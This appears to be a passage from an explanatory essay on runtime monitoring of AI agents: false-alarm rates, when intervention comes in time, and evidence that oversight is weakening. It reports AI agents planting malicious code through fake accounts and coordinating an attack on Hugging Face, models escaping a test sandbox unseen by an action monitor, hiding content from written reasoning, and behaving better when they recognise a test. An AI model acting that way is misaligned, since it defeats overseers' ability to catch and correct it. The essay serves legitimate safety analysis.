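| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is true. In general, if r is the share of actions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

P(harmful | alarm) = dr / (dr + f(1 − r)).

When harm is rare, the share of alarms that are true depends much more on the false-alarm rate f than on the detection rate d. Perfect detection would add only five true alarms, whereas reducing f from 1% to 0.01% would cut false alarms from 9,999 to about 100, so that nearly half of all alarms would be true.

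A person who took five minutes to check each alarm would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks. Developers therefore often monitor in stages. If a second monitor with the same accuracy checked the 10,094 flagged actions, and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, but the second monitor would miss five more cases. The mistakes of two language models are unlikely to be fully independent, however, since both may flag the same harmless actions.

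Serious incidents can be extremely rare even among flagged transcripts. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but that scan missed some runs that also had internet access. After finding a fourth incident among those runs, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. A search like this is feasible after the event, when a false alarm uses only some computation.

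False alarms cost more when the monitor blocks actions. In a run of 200 harmless actions, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would interrupt at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%,

if its mistakes were independent. Users might then switch the monitor off or approve every request without reading it.

### Whether intervention comes in time

Runtime monitoring can prevent harm only if detection and response are both complete before the harm occurs. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents took place in January 2026, but the company didn't discover it until August. By then it could still notify those affected and correct the cause, but it could not stop the run.

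Developers can have a monitor check each action before the agent carries it out, or review the record afterwards. Checking first can prevent harm, but it slows the agent down and the monitor has to decide quickly. A later review can use a larger model and more context, but the action has already taken place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sandboxes, reviews of code changes and automatic blocking apart from after-the-fact monitoring, and assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

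If the agent damages a file that has a backup, a review an hour later may be soon enough. An email, a bank transfer to a stranger or the publication of private data is much harder to undo, so the agent's action has to be checked beforehand. A developer can also make more actions reversible, for example by keeping backups or holding outgoing messages for ten minutes. These measures give a slow monitor more time, but they don't make it more accurate.

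Harm is also hard to stop if no single step looks harmful. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) also describes, for example, how Mythos 5 used fake accounts to get malicious code into an open-source project. Programmers open accounts, propose changes to projects and comment in support of changes every day. A monitor that checked each request separately might have allowed most of these steps. They were harmful because of their combination and the agent's purpose.

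A monitor can connect such steps if it reads the whole history, but this can be expensive. Suppose a run has 500 steps of 2,000 tokens each, and the monitor rereads everything at every step. It then processes

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 500) ≈ 250 million tokens,

or about 250 times the length of the run. Storing the results of earlier processing, as in Anthropic's self-assessment, avoids most of this work. A running summary is another option, but it may leave out the detail that would have connected two steps.

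Sometimes different agents take the steps. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages, and a monitor that watched only one agent would have seen only part of the plan. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* counts communication between agents as a source of evidence separate from activations, reasoning and actions. Schneider's framework can cover this case if a "run" means the combined steps of all the agents. The monitor must then be able to stop all of them, including any that belong to other companies.

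### Monitoring is becoming harder

The argument for relying on monitors is weaker if they are likely to get worse, even if they work well now. For *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026, the AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and non-profit organisations. Taylor and colleagues concluded that today's oversight methods largely work, but only because current systems have features that future ones may lack. For example, current models often reason in readable text, and they store memories and exchange messages in text too. Future models might instead use lists of numbers that people can't read, or keep changing their weights while in use. Taylor and colleagues identified more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate. They consider each uncertain, but think together they make deterioration likely unless developers act.

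The institute followed this with measurements in December, when Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. Models can solve harder problems without written reasoning, and they are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. 凤凰网科技 adds that models still have difficulty leaving content out over tens of thousands of words, and that the institute had no data on how often this happens in ordinary use.

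In another test, the institute told models to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. A newer, unnamed model succeeded in 32% of its attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complex actions.

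These tests measure what models can do when instructed, so they do not show how often a model would evade a monitor unprompted. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Models may become better behaved at the same time, as Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) points out. The number of undetected harmful acts depends on both changes:

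undetected acts = harmful acts × share that the monitor misses.

If harmful acts fell from 100 to 10 per million runs while the share the monitor missed rose from 15% to 45%, undetected acts would fall from 15 to 4.5. But the developer learns about harmful acts mainly through the monitor, so as it misses a larger share of them, a fall in recorded misconduct becomes weaker evidence that misconduct has fallen.

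### Anthropic's interpretability team changes its priorities

The same problem is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies models' internal workings, has turned from trying to explain neural networks fully to more immediate safety work.

Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team is therefore working on monitors that inspect activations directly.

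Such monitors could, for example, translate activations into ordinary language, which Anthropic trained Claude to do in a study of what it calls natural language autoencoders. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations. According to 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the announcement, Anthropic does not yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be a main line of defence, but they can already flag problems that other monitors may miss.

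The announcement only partly supports the argument for monitoring. The team has moved away from seeking a complete account of how a model works, which is the most ambitious form of the first half of the claim about forward passes. But it still studies how models generalise from their training, which is predictive work. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help find the causes of misconduct and anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment, meaning how well its conduct matches what its developers intend.

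### What developers still need prediction for

The experts the institute interviewed disagreed about whether monitoring actions and blocking, undoing or regenerating suspicious ones will be enough to prevent harm. If it is, developers can rely mainly on safeguards during use, but otherwise they need stronger evidence beforehand that the model itself is aligned. There are several reasons to think they will need at least some of this evidence.

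A monitor's detection rate is itself a prediction. If a monitor catches 95 of 100 harmful actions in a test, random variation alone makes any true rate from about 89% to 98% plausible, and future attacks may differ from those in the test. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, reports that one monitor missed at most 0.5% of harmful actions in standard tests but up to 23% when the attacks were better prepared. A developer who gave an agent wider permissions because of the standard result would greatly underestimate the risk from better-prepared attacks.

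A monitor can be easier to test than an agent is to forecast, because testers can give the monitor thousands of recorded or invented actions without letting any of them take effect, and can correct it when it fails. This argument works for rules that ordinary software can check, but it is weaker for monitors that are themselves language models, because their mistakes on unfamiliar cases are hard to foresee for the same reasons as an agent's.

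Developers also have to decide whether to release a model, and with what permissions, before there is any ordinary use to monitor, so they need at least a rough forecast of how often it will misbehave and how serious the results could be. The base rate in the example above is one such forecast, and without it a company cannot tell how many reviewers to hire. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now have far less time to study models before release, so these forecasts may be getting worse.

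A developer can reduce the problem by releasing a model in stages, starting with a few users and narrow permissions, monitoring the results, and then widening access. Data from each stage helps forecast the next. But a first stage without incidents cannot rule out rare harm, and someone still has to judge whether that stage is safe enough to begin.

The period before release also carries risks. The break-in at Hugging Face and the institute's incident both happened during tests, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as now emerging earlier, during development. The tests that a forecast depends on can cause harm, which is a reason to start monitoring before release. Developers also have to assess a model before they test it with dangerous tools or use it internally, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes a review process for that stage.

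Explanation may also reveal problems that a monitor reading only the model's actions would miss. When Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4.5 through its existing alignment tests, the rate of misconduct fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that researchers at Anthropic then identified a pattern in the activations associated with recognising a test, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misconduct then rose to about 8%.

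The 8% showed that the 0% could not be taken as evidence of safety. It is not a forecast of misconduct in real use, because the change to the activations only partly removed the model's awareness of the tests and may have had other effects. Monitors can also read activations, the method that exposed the problem, but the researchers had to change the activations to show that they affected the model's behaviour.

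Fixing a known cause can also prevent many incidents at once. A monitor might have stopped each of the four Claude runs that reached real systems, but correcting the faulty connection protects every later run in that environment, including those in which the monitor would have missed the attack. Causes inside a model are much harder to establish. Google DeepMind's team wants to determine rigorously why a model took a harmful action, but in a passage Henry quotes, it wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long runs by agents. Henry notes that METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack never uses the word "activation". After an incident, developers may have to keep running agents for months before anyone can explain it, relying on monitors and restricted permissions to prevent another.
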